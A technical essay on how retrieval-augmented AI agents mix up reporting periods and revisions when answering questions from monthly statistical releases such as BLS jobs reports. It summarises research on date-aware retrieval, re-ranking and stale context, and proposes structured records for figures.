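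Software has to cut a report into passages before an index can return part of it. In a jobs report, the title and opening sentences name the month, but a later paragraph may only describe a change "over the month". On its own, that paragraph could come from any issue, and neither keyword search nor an embedding can recover the month because it isn't in the text.

Chen and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem, in which the text still gives some idea of the time, unlike "over the month". They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each with a matching question, and prepared one version with exact dates and another with vague phrases such as "in the following years". The embedding model MPNet found the right passage for 79.1 percent of the questions when the dates were exact and 67.1 percent when they were vague. Keyword search fell from 55.7 to 45.9 percent. In one example, changing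 "In June 1941" to "Around the mid-1940s" moved a passage from second place to fifteenth.

One remedy keeps the first search unchanged. A small language model then estimates a date range for each result, and a filter drops any result whose range doesn't overlap with the period in the question. If too few results are left, the software fetches more and checks those too. This method raised the share of questions with a correct result by 15.7 percent.

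A filter that only requires dates to overlap can still let through passages about much longer periods, though. In one of their examples, the question is about the Cold War before 1975. One result compares Cold War alliances with those of the Napoleonic era, so its date range is 1799 to 1991 and it passes the filter. In an index of economic reports, a passage that covers the whole of 2026 would pass a filter for any month of that year.

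Scheduled reports allow a simpler fix that involves no guessing. When the software splits a report into passages, it can copy the title, reference period and release date onto each one before it computes the embeddings. The labels have to be right, though. If the software takes the period from the release date, it will label the August report, published on September 4, as September's, and the September report as October's. A search limited to September 2026 will then return the August report and exclude the September report.

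A wrong label is worse than no label, because the agent receives a single result that appears to match the request exactly. Subtracting a month from the release date would correct the labels on these two reports, but not on a delayed one such as the September 2025 issue. The file's save date is no more reliable. The safest source for the label is the period in the report's title, which the software can check against the opening sentence before it stores the passage.

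### Addresses that BLS reuses

A correct link can lead to the wrong edition if the publisher replaces the page at each release. *When the Numbers Are Off*, a 2025 post from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill, discusses a BLS revision that took 258,000 jobs off the totals for May and June. Its references include the BLS summary of August 1, 2025, which is the correct release date for the July report quoted above. But the link has no date in it and appears to be the standing address for whichever summary is current. If so, a reader who followed it after the next release to check the 258,000 figure would find another month's report.

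The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also keeps permanent copies of its reports. In a statement about the September 2020 figures, it directed readers to an archived report whose web address contains the release date, October 2, 2020. Links like this lead to the same edition even after newer reports come out.

When each new edition of a report replaces the last at the same web address, an agent following an old citation may open a newer edition and mistake its figures for those of the cited month. It may also copy a figure from a search result extract taken from an older version of the page, so a user who clicks the link will find a different number. The agent should open the page, check the month in its title, and cite the archived copy if there is one.

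### Old pages in the search results

Search systems can favour newer pages to reduce such mix-ups, but this has a drawback. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test from monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. When a fact such as a basketball player's team changed between snapshots, they wrote a question about it and kept both the old and the new page in the index. The full collection has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, and they used 10,000 of the questions in their experiments.

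The search engine in the test could reduce a document's score as it aged, using a Gaussian curve. In its basic form, the weight of a document of age *d* is

*w* = exp(−*d*² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls. If σ were one month, a report one month old would keep 61 percent of its score and a report two months old would keep 14 percent. The table shows how often the top five results included a page or passage with the current answer, and how often they included one with an outdated answer.

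| Search method | Current answer found | Outdated answer found |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, no date weighting | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Keywords, with date weighting | 70.2% | 49.5% |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 73.1% | 55.1% |
| BGE-M3 embeddings with re-ranking | 77.5% | 56.8% |

Without date weighting, keyword search found the old answers slightly more often than the current ones. Weighting removed many of the old pages but also some of the current ones, possibly because newer pages on other subjects took their places. Re-ranking brought in a few more passages of both kinds, so it improved the match to the topic but did little to separate old answers from current ones.

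An outdated passage in the search results can also make a model less accurate, even when the current passage is there too. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.2 percent of questions correctly when it had the current passage and an irrelevant one. When an outdated passage replaced the irrelevant one, its accuracy fell to 83.0 percent and its false answers rose from 4.1 to 10.1 percent. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 79.8 to 55.6 percent. Both models' prompts included the current date, the date of each document and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

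Putting the newest passage first helped Llama 70B, which answered 90.1 percent of questions correctly in that order and 75.1 percent with the oldest passage first. It hurt Qwen 7B, which answered 42.1 percent correctly with the newest first and 70.0 percent with the oldest first. These are 2024 models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but a developer who sorts results by date should test the effect on the model in use.

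Ouyang and colleagues use old and new versions of the same article, and they list as a limitation that these resemble each other more than pages on the open web do. That resemblance makes the test more relevant to statistical reports, because successive issues are also similar. A more important limitation here is that an old answer in their data is one that is no longer true. August's payroll figure remains a figure for August after the September report comes out, and some users will want it.

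### How re-rankers treat dates

A re-ranker could in principle correct the first search by comparing the dates of the results. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on 7,316 questions about the latest state of a fact, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with 51 timestamped Wikipedia passages. One contained the current answer, and the others were either outdated or came from the current page but lacked the answer.

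Because each question has only one right passage, the score for a question is 1 divided by the rank of that passage, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. The best model on average, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored 66.3 out of 100 when the question contained words such as "most recent" and 58.5 when only the tense showed that the user wanted the current answer. Several other models did better without such words than with them.

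Between 84 and 98 percent of the wrong passages that the re-rankers placed above the right one were outdated. An and colleagues conclude that re-rankers are biased towards older, detailed passages. But the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all the wrong passages were outdated. If nine in ten were, then about 90 percent of the wrong passages placed above the right one would be outdated even in a random order.

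Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of dates alone in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, and their results point the other way. They had seven language models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries, then added invented publication dates to the ranked list. The dates increased by one year per passage, from January 1, 1926 for the top passage to January 1, 2025 for the last. The models then ranked the list again.

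The passages in the top ten became newer by 0.8 to 4.8 years on average, depending on the model and the set of queries. This average effect was modest, since completely reversing the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer, but individual passages moved a long way, one of them by 95 places. In a separate test with pairs of equally relevant passages, adding an old date to the preferred passage and a new date to the other reversed up to 25 percent of choices on average.

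The design probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. The top ten started with the oldest possible dates, so any change in its membership made it newer, even if the change had nothing to do with the dates. Ranking the list again with the same date on every passage would show how much the top ten changes anyway. The differences between models are more informative. On one set of queries, Llama 3 8B made its top ten newer by 4.8 years and GPT-4o by 1.4.

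The two studies can both be right. Fang and colleagues added dates irrelevant to the question, and the rankings changed. In An and colleagues' tests the dates were essential, but the re-rankers often failed to use them. An agent's developer can't assume from either result that a re-ranker will place the September passage above the August one when both are dated.

### Choosing a period before a version

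An and colleagues also compared several ways of making a re-ranker use dates. They tested each on the questions about changing facts and on a set of general questions in which they gave every question and passage a random date. The scores below use the same scale as before, so higher is better.

| Method | Changing facts | General questions with random dates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B with its default instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
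| TempRALM, which adds a score for time | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| MRAG, which handles relevance and time in separate modules | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| Revised instruction favouring changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Revised instruction favouring general questions | 68.9 | 62.3 |

Adding a score for time gained 15 points on the set where the newest passage was correct and lost 21 on the set where the dates were random. Careless labelling could cause a similar loss, because a wrong date is as uninformative as a random one. Revised instructions for the re-ranker avoided most of the loss. A language model produced them by studying the re-ranker's mistakes and rewriting its instruction over several rounds, and the researchers kept the versions that best balanced results on the two sets.

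All the questions about changing facts in this comparison ask for the latest answer, so a method can score well by preferring new passages, but it might then fail on a question about the past. Suppose someone asks in November 2026 what BLS first reported for payroll growth in August. The answer is 162,000, from the report of September 4. The newest report, published on November 6, gives real figures of 186,000 for August and 165,000 for October, but either would be a wrong answer to this question.

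Cao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Re³*, separate two tasks that a preference for new pages combines. One part of their system matches the time in the question with the time in each document, and another compares conflicting versions of a fact and removes the obsolete ones. Across three public benchmarks and their own, which has more than 1.3 million examples, they report answers 9.7 percent more accurate on average than those of the strongest competing methods, and up to 25.2 percent more accurate on difficult questions about changing facts. The separation suits statistics well, but the removal step needs care because a question about a first print calls for the version that BLS has since revised.

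A developer can apply the same separation to statistical reports by storing two dates for each. Let *R*(*p*, *t*) be the set of releases available at time *t* that give a value for reference period *p*. The earliest release in the set contains the first print, and the latest contains the current estimate. On November 20, the set for September 2026 contains the October 2 report, which gives a gain of 29,000, and the November 6 report, which gives a gain of 60,000. The August report isn't in the set, even if its wording closely matches the query. The newest report is in the set, but only its September figure answers the query.

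A strict filter can enforce this rule only if it uses the period each figure covers, because one report can contain figures for several months. Filtering by release date for September 2026 would return the August report. Filtering for the September edition would find the first published September figure but exclude the revised one in the October report.

Han and colleagues built a system that stores facts in roughly this way. A language model extracts each fact and its date from the documents, and the system keeps facts separate even if they differ only in date. It then gives a score of zero to any fact outside the question's period. But with only one date per fact, the three BLS estimates for September 2026 would look like conflicting values for the same month. If the system also stored the release date, the agent could choose among them.

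The order of searching and filtering also matters. Han and colleagues' system first selects the facts most similar to the question and then removes those from the wrong period. If the question is about September and the first step selects only August facts, nothing will be left after filtering. Filtering first avoids this problem when every figure has a reliable period label. When the system has to extract the periods from the text, the repeated search that Chen and colleagues use is an alternative.

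Sometimes a search should return nothing. On October 1, 2026, for example, no report covered September. If the software then drops the filter, the agent will get the August report again. Ouyang and colleagues found that models gave more false answers when the results contained only outdated information than when they contained nothing useful. When the results contained nothing useful, the models more often said that they didn't know. Returning an empty result is therefore safer than returning an outdated report.

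## Reading a figure and keeping its date

An agent that has opened the September 2026 jobs report still has to copy the right number and keep it matched with the correct month through to its final answer. Reports usually show earlier periods for comparison, so the agent has to choose between figures. The September report, for example, contains that month's payroll gain of 29,000 and the revised August gain of 133,000.

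### Values and column headings

Company accounts add another difficulty because neighbouring columns may cover periods of different lengths. The table below is invented, but many quarterly reports have a similar layout.

| $ million | Three months to September 30, 2026 | Three months to September 30, 2025 | Nine months to September 30, 2026 | Nine months to September 30, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
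| Revenue | 412 | 388 | 1,205 | 1,131 |
| Operating profit | 37 | 41 | 118 | 109 |

On a printed page, "three months" typically appears once above two columns, with only the years directly over the figures. After software converts the page to plain text, the model may receive a line that reads "2026 2025 2026 2025" and below it "Revenue 412 388 1,205 1,131". To find revenue for the third quarter of 2025, it has to work out that the first two columns cover three months and take the second number. If it looks only for "2025", it may return 1,131, the total for nine months. If it reads one column too far to the left, it will return 412, the figure for the same quarter of 2026.

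A missing value can cause a similar error before the model reads the table. If the conversion software drops the dash that BLS shows for unemployment in October 2025, every later value in the row moves one place to the left, and a model that counts the columns correctly will give November's rate for October.

In their study of company filings, Jiang and colleagues describe a model that assigned two figures to the wrong years. The question was about the geography of a company's revenue, and the correct percentages were 70 for 2022 and 65 for 2023. The model returned both numbers but swapped the years, so a fall of five percentage points became a rise. Someone who checked only whether both percentages appeared in the filings would have missed the error.

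Time mismatches made up about 5 percent of the errors on questions about changes over several years, even though the models had the right passages. Another 8 percent or so were false trends, which may include some swapped years. These shares are rough because they combine 17 models of very different ability, and three of those models also assigned the error labels. A label counted if any of the three chose it. The questions were answerable, since human experts got 85.9 percent of them right, about twice the best model's score.

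### How a model links a value to its label

Researchers call the link between a label and its value "binding". In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied it by giving nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asking questions such as "Who loves pie?" They found that the models combine three ways of reaching the answer. A model can work out that "pie" is in the second clause and take the name from there, look for the name paired with "pie", or follow a direct pointer to the answer that it formed while processing the text.

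To tell these apart, the researchers ran a model on two lists and copied part of its internal state from the second run into the first. In one example, the first list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second list, Ann is in second place and loves pie, and the question is about her. After the copying, a model that relies on position answers the question about Tim with "jam", the second item in the first list. A model that relies on the paired word answers "ale", which goes with Ann in the first list. A model that uses a direct pointer answers "pie", which goes with Ann in the second list.

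In lists of 20 pairs, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from pairs close to the right position. The paired words and direct pointers partly made up for this imprecision.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested sentences built from templates, in which each label was close to its value and no item appeared twice. A table cell has both a row label and a column heading, which may be hundreds of words away, and the same value may appear in several columns. If models read tables the same way they read these sentences, mistakes in the middle of a wide table should land in a neighbouring column. The experiments altered the models' internal states, so they show how a model finds an answer but don't measure how often it picks the wrong one.

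A developer could make tables more like the sentences in the study by putting the period beside every value. With "September 2026: +29,000; August 2026: +133,000", an agent doesn't have to count columns. The developer can easily test whether this reduces errors by asking the same questions about both formats.

### When collection dates mislead

Web tools often return the date on which they fetched a page. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this collection date can lead a model to a wrong answer when it already has the right text.

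Researchers gave each model two versions of a Wikipedia page. Each version came with a revision time (when an editor saved it) and a collection date. One question asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for as of July 16, 2025. The researchers then swapped the two versions' collection dates.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team on the page | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
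| Revision date | August 30, 2024 | July 8, 2025 |
| Collection date, arrangement A | July 17, 2025 | July 16, 2025 |
| Collection date, arrangement B | July 16, 2025 | July 17, 2025 |

The newer version was already eight days old on the requested date, so the answer should be the Boston Bruins in both arrangements. The prompt defined the two kinds of date and included a note that a tool can fetch a version after its revision. Each model received both arrangements twice, once with each version first, to balance out any effect of order.

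The researchers ran this test on 595 pages with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the expected wording, ignoring details such as capital letters and punctuation. Moving the question date from the newer version to the older one lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1 to 28.3 percent, and Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 51.0 to 3.7 percent. Answers that matched the older version rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points, so the models mostly switched to the old fact.

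A second test used 128 other pages and included a prompt telling the models not to choose between versions by collection date. Accuracy in each arrangement was as follows.

| Model | A: question date on newer version | B: question date on older version | A, with instruction to ignore collection dates | B, with the same instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 27.0% | 66.0% | 23.8% |
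| Phi-4 | 49.2% | 6.6% | 48.0% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 63.3% | 15.6% | 64.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.8% | 27.3% | 71.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.4% | 20.7% | 74.2% | 23.4% |

With the instruction, the swap still lowered scores by 37.9 to 50.8 points. In another test, the models were told that both texts were archived versions of the same page and that fetching an old version later doesn't update it. The swap then lowered scores by 42.2 to 57.8 points, so the models probably hadn't simply mistaken the older text for a live page.

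In arrangement B, the tool collected the version with the question date first, so the models might instead have preferred whichever version was collected first. Oh and colleagues checked this by replacing the day after the question date with the day before, so that the version with the question date was collected second. Accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points. The effect also remained when they wrote the question date with the month's name and left the collection dates in number form, so the models weren't just matching identical strings.

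The effect of swapping the collection dates depended on how far they were from the question date. When they were one and seven days after the question, swapping them lowered the accuracy of four of the models by 28.2 to 38.9 points but did not affect Qwen2.5-7B. Swapping them changed accuracy on the same kind of question by no more than 2.7 points when both dates were months after the question.

### Fictional records and stronger models

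A model might have given the old team because it remembered that team from training. To rule this out, the researchers wrote 128 records about invented organisations, including companies that moved their headquarters from one fictional city to another. Without collection dates, the five open-weight models correctly answered 96.9 to 100 percent of the questions about these records. The swap lowered accuracy by 92.2 to 95.7 percentage points, so the effect doesn't depend on remembered facts.

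Models started from nearly perfect scores on the invented records and had further to fall, so the larger loss doesn't mean that they are more easily misled about fiction. The invented records also lack clues found on real pages. The newer version of Jordan Harris's page, for example, lists the Blue Jackets under "former teams". The researchers didn't test how much such clues help.

Turning on Qwen3.5-35B's thinking mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, reduced its loss on the 128 Wikipedia pages from 30.1 to 11.1 points. (The 30.1 is smaller than the loss in the table because the model chose its words with some randomness in this comparison.) Reasoning did not always keep the loss small. Of two other models that always reason, Ministral-3-14B lost 13.1 points and Nemotron-3-Nano lost 51.8.

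OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did far better on the same pages. At high reasoning effort, the swap lowered Astra's score by 1.2 points and Fable's by 0.4. At low effort, the drops were 0.8 and 2.3 points, respectively. None of these changes was clearly different from zero. On the fictional records, both models were always right at high effort.

At low effort, Claude's score on the fictional records fell by 14.1 points, mostly because the scoring was strict. In arrangement B, 220 of its 256 responses matched the new answer exactly, 14 added other words to it, 21 mentioned both answers, and only one gave the old answer alone. Some of the 21 might confuse a reader, but mentioning both answers is a different error from choosing the old one.

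A developer can't use these results to estimate how often a working agent will make the mistake. The researchers chose collection dates on or near the question date, but they actually fetched the pages 178 to 755 days after the later question dates. A similar situation could arise if a tool fetches an old copy from a mirror site today and has a newer version stored from yesterday, but the researchers didn't measure how often this happens.

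The researchers also showed the models the true collection date, which was the same for both versions. Accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than without the date, and the difference was statistically clear in three of the five models. The date itself may not be the cause, because adding the fields and filling them with "unknown" also lowered accuracy. Either way, an agent has little use for the collection date when answering a question about payrolls, so the software can keep it in the tool trace for debugging and leave it out of the text the model reads.

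### Old documents that no longer apply

The collection-date test always included the newer version, but an agent that has only an old document may follow it even when the model could give the current answer without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the accepted answer had changed. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies.

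The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept those the model answered correctly. They then added one outdated document and counted how many of the correct answers became wrong. With a neutral heading that gave only the document's year, 37 percent of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30 percent of a Llama model's became wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the shares rose to 75 and 66 percent.

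The results with the neutral heading are the fairer measure of judgment, because a model that follows the document after an explicit instruction has done what the user asked. But many real systems include such an instruction to stop the model from relying on its memory. The instruction helps when the document is current and makes the answer worse when the document is old. The models followed current documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials.

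Another experiment tested whether a model could tell from the dates when a document had stopped applying. For 50 of the cases, the researchers kept the old document and the question the same but changed the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. They measured

*G* = (share choosing the old answer while it was valid) − (share choosing it afterwards).

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. When the prompt included only dates, the gaps were small. When it included the end date of the old guidance, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

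Ahmed and colleagues correctly conclude that models don't reliably infer from dates whether a source is still valid, but the dates in this test weren't enough to determine that. A 2019 guideline may still apply in 2025, and a model can't tell if it no longer does unless it recalls the change or another document mentions it. Stating the end date, when the software has it, is more dependable than asking the model whether a source is out of date, because in another experiment models sometimes recognised that a document was outdated or uncertain and followed it anyway.

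A payroll figure needs slightly different treatment from a medical guideline. The figure of 162,000 is still the first published estimate for August 2026, but it was the current estimate only until October 2. A useful end date for a statistic therefore marks when that estimate stopped being current, while the reference period remains August 2026.

*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that is closer to business statistics. In one question, the model must find how much an invented grocer reduced food waste in the second quarter of 2024. It receives the correct document, irrelevant and false documents, and a document that is 6 months to 3 years older and gives a value that was accurate at the time. The old document has no "archived" label, so only its date shows that it is outdated. A careful reader could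 reject it on that basis, because a document from 2023 can't report a result for the second quarter of 2024.

The proposed method looks for the document that seems sufficient to answer the question and lets the model predict its next word with the most confidence. It reportedly beat the other methods tested on average, with its largest gains on these questions. But it scores each document separately, without comparing dates. An old report with a clear figure could score as highly as the current one, so a system for statistics would still need a date check.

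### Several updates in one conversation

An agent that runs for weeks can accumulate several values for the same month. By late November 2026, its conversation history might contain both 29,000 and 60,000 for September payrolls. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "stale binding" for answers that give an old value of the right item.

In the simplest test, the text repeatedly assigned new values to one variable, with unrelated lines in between, and the model then had to give the current value. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when there was only one value and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the same variable. Larger models handled more updates but still made mistakes with 64 old values. They made no mistakes when the text was just as long but contained no updates.

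Repeating an old value near the question can make a model more likely to answer with it, even if the value is clearly labeled as old. When the researchers moved a mention labeled historical closer to the question, Qwen's rate of answering with the old value rose from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position. If an agent runs on a weaker model, ending its notes with a comparison such as "August was 162,000" could have a similar effect.

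The models hadn't lost the current value in these cases. A simple classifier that read Qwen's internal state gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 percent even when the model's answer was an old one. The problem seems to arise in attention, the part of a model that decides how much each earlier word influences the next one. Guo and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to old values,

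ρ = *A*(old) / (*A*(old) + *A*(current)),

where each *A* is the total attention on values of that kind. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, after an adjustment for length.

Old values can together outweigh the current one just because there are more of them. Suppose the current value has an attention weight of 2 and each of four old values has a weight of 1. The current value has more weight than any other single value, but the old ones together have 4/6 of the total. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of the errors in the researchers' tests. This requires access to the model's internals, so developers who use a model through a company's online service usually can't do it.

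Stronger models often failed to track the contents of 16 storage slots through a log of 2,048 moves. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Claude's other responses ran out of space. Both answered all 40 correctly when they were given the final contents. This task is much harder than choosing among three payroll estimates, so the scores don't predict how often these models would choose the wrong estimate. But the comparison suggests giving a model the current figure instead of a long history from which to reconstruct it.

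### Dates lost in notes

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents often condense what they read into notes, and one agent may pass a summary to another. These notes and summaries can omit the month a figure belongs to, as in this invented example.

| Stage | Text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report of September 4 | "Payrolls rose by 162,000 in August." | Nothing |
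| First agent's note | "Latest BLS report: payrolls +162,000" | The month and the release date |
| Summary for the next agent | "Labour market: payrolls +162,000, unemployment 4.1%" | The month and the report |
| Answer in mid-October | "Payrolls rose by 162,000 in September." | The correct month |

Each agent copies the number correctly. The second agent is asked about September and has a figure with no month, so it assigns the figure to September. Checking the answer against the summary won't reveal the mistake, because nothing in the summary contradicts it.

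Words such as "latest" and "last month" can be misread later, even when the note is otherwise complete. In a note from September 20, "last month" means August, but an agent that reads it on October 13 may think it means September. "September payrolls +29,000" is safer because it names the month, but it leaves out the vintage, so an agent that finds it in late November can't tell that BLS has since raised the estimate to 60,000.

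Guo and colleagues gave their models complete histories, so their results don't show how often a summary drops a month. The results do suggest that summarizing a history can help by removing old values that might distract the model, but that a careless summary can also remove the labels that show which value is which.

Telling the agent to write full dates in its notes is easy, but the agent may not always comply. Software can enforce the rule by rejecting any note in which a statistic lacks a reference period and a release date. This helps only if the period is correct, and an agent whose note is rejected might add the month from the question just to get the note accepted.

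### A record that keeps the parts together

A more reliable remedy is to store each figure and its month in a structured record and pass the whole record between steps. The software then keeps the two together, so the model doesn't have to match them. A record for the first published September figure could look like this.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Measure | Monthly change in nonfarm payrolls, seasonally adjusted |
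| Value | +29,000 jobs |
| Reference period | September 2026 |
| Release | BLS, *The Employment Situation*, September 2026 |
| Release date | October 2, 2026 |
| Replaced on | November 6, 2026 |
| Source | Archived copy of the October 2 report |

The "replaced on" field stays empty until the next estimate comes out. The software then creates a new record for the 60,000 and keeps the old one in case someone asks for the first print.

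To answer a question, the model identifies the measure, the period and whether the user wants the first or the current estimate. Ordinary code then takes all the records for that measure and period, removes any released after the time in question, and picks the earliest or latest of the rest. August's 162,000 could not appear in an answer about September because its reference period doesn't match.

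Code can also write the central sentence by filling in a template, such as "BLS estimated on [release date] that payrolls changed by [value] in [reference period]." The code fills every blank from the same record, so the model can't attach a different month. If no record qualifies, the code writes that BLS hasn't yet published a figure for that month.

Oh and colleagues tested the selection step on their 595 pages. For questions about the earlier date, code gave the model only the latest version that existed at that time. Accuracy was 15.0 to 30.9 points higher than when the models saw both versions without collection dates. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, improved from 37.6 to 68.6 percent. The models still wrote the answers themselves, so the test doesn't show how much a template would add. Even with the right version, they scored only 56.6 to 71.8 percent, so many errors had other causes.

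Each source needs software to extract its figures, and someone has to repair it when a table's layout changes. For figures from the BLS database, the software also has to look up the release date elsewhere. Templates are less flexible than free writing. A sentence comparing two months needs two records, and both should normally come from the same release. On October 2, the comparison would be a slowdown from 133,000 to 29,000, because the earlier August figure of 162,000 had been revised.

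For most questions about a past month, the time limit should be the present, so that the search includes later corrections. Suppose an agency publishes a figure on October 2 and corrects a mistake in it on October 5. A limit of October 2 returns the uncorrected figure, which is right for a historian studying what people knew that day but wrong for someone who wants the best figure today. Oh and colleagues note that their own selection rule can discard later corrections in this way.

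Records don't help if the user's "2023" means a fiscal year and the agent assumes a calendar year, and they don't stop the model from adding a misleading sentence after the template. They also depend on correct dates. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking documents partly by date reduced how often old documents overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could favour the outdated documents.

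The most serious weakness arises when the software creates the record. If it reads one column too far to the left in the September report, it may store August's revised gain of 133,000 as the September figure. The selection code will then find a record with the right period and release date, and the template will produce a false sentence: "BLS estimated on October 2, 2026 that payrolls changed by +133,000 in September 2026." To make this mistake detectable, the software can save the original row and its column headings with the record.

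## Why the wrong figure looks authoritative

A user normally sees a finished sentence and a link, not the tool trace behind them. If the sentence assigns a real BLS figure to the wrong month, it will pass most of the checks a careful reader would think to make.

### An invented number and a misdated one

Suppose two agents answer the question about US payroll growth in September 2026, and both are wrong. One invents a gain of 95,000. The other gives 162,000, the first estimate for August. Both link to the September jobs report of October 2, which put the gain at 29,000. (An agent that invents a number may also invent the report, but then the link fails and the reader needn't look any further.)

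| Check | Invented: 95,000 | Misdated: 162,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the publisher an official agency? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the report about payrolls? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the size plausible? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the report give this number for payroll growth? | No | Yes, as the earlier estimate for August |
| Do other reliable pages give it? | No | Yes, pages about August |
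| Is it the BLS figure for September? | No | No |

A reader can expose the invented number by searching the report for it. The same search makes the misdated number look right, because the September report gives August's old estimate of 162,000 alongside the revised one. The report also lists the second agent's unemployment rate, 4.1 percent, as the August rate.

One page can contain many such matches. In its report for October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put October's payroll gain at 165,000. The same few paragraphs contain 133,000 and 186,000 for August, 29,000 and 60,000 for September, and an average of 48,000 for the 12 months before October. Further down, an explanation of sampling error uses hypothetical monthly gains of 50,000 and 250,000. If an agent invented either of those two figures for October, a text search would still find a match by chance.

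Checking a second source can make a reader more confident in the wrong answer. A search for "162,000" could lead to the original August report or to a copy, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation August 2026* (2026) on a website about interest rates. The two pages agree because they contain the same report, which covers August, so the copy is not independent confirmation.

### Unemployment changes too little

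A plausibility check will catch an agent that reports unemployment of 14 percent, but not one that gives last month's rate instead of this month's, because the rate hardly changes from month to month. These are the seasonally adjusted BLS rates for the last 24 published months, including the revisions BLS made to the 2025 figures in January 2026.

| Month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | | 4.0 | 4.3 |
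| February | | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| March | | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| April | | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| May | | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| June | | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| July | | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| August | | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| September | | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| October | | – | 4.1 |
| November | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| December | 4.1 | 4.4 | |

The rate was unchanged in 6 of the 24 months and moved by 0.1 percentage points in 15. It moved by 0.2 points in the other three, all in 2025. An agent that always gave the previous month's rate would therefore have been within 0.1 points in 21 of 24 months, or 88 percent of the time. (The count compares November 2024 with October's 4.1 percent, and November 2025 with September because there is no October figure.)

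Even a mistake of a whole year can be hard to notice. Eleven of the last 12 months have a published rate for the same month a year earlier, and in eight of them the two rates were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. In May they were identical. The largest gap was in November 2026, when the rate was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier.

These changes are also small compared with the uncertainty in the survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the 90 percent confidence interval for a monthly change at about plus or minus 0.3 percentage points when the unemployment rate is around 6 percent. The interval should be somewhat narrower at 4 percent, but a difference of 0.1 points still gives a reader no reason to suspect an answer.

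The narrow range also makes it harder to tell what went wrong. The table contains every tenth of a point from 4.0 to 4.5, so any rate an agent made up in that range would match at least one real month. An unemployment rate that matches a prior period could therefore easily be a guess.

A reader who notices a small difference may assume it is a revision. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics updated its seasonal adjustments for 2025, it changed the unemployment rate by 0.1 points in 4 of the 10 published months from January to November. A 0.1-point difference is also the most common one between consecutive months. Someone who reads 4.1 percent in an answer and finds 4.2 percent on the BLS website can't tell from the size of the gap whether the agent used an old estimate or the wrong month.

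The missing month is a harder case because any number given for it is wrong. Gould (2025), in *Federal layoffs trigger a sharp slowdown in job growth*, called October 2025 the first gap in the history of the survey's unemployment rate. An answer of 4.4 percent for that month would fit between September's 4.4 and November's 4.5. The Bureau of Labor Statistics didn't produce a rate for the fourth quarter of 2025 either, and it calculated the annual average from 11 months. An agent could average November and December and present the result as the official quarterly rate, and a reader couldn't tell from its size that no official rate exists.

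### Payroll growth changes too much

Payroll growth, by contrast, varies so much that a reader has little basis for rejecting any ordinary-looking number. In the Economic Policy Institute's table *Monthly change and three-month moving average of payroll employment, January 2023–June 2026*, compiled from BLS data, monthly job growth differed from the previous month's by at least 19,000 jobs in each of the 20 months from November 2024 to June 2026. The median difference was 98,000. The largest was 370,000, between a loss of 156,000 in February 2026 and a gain of 214,000 in March.

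In 12 of those 20 months, the previous month's figure had the opposite sign, so an agent that used it would have reported a loss of jobs as a gain, or a gain as a loss. By contrast, using the previous month's unemployment rate would usually have changed the answer by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

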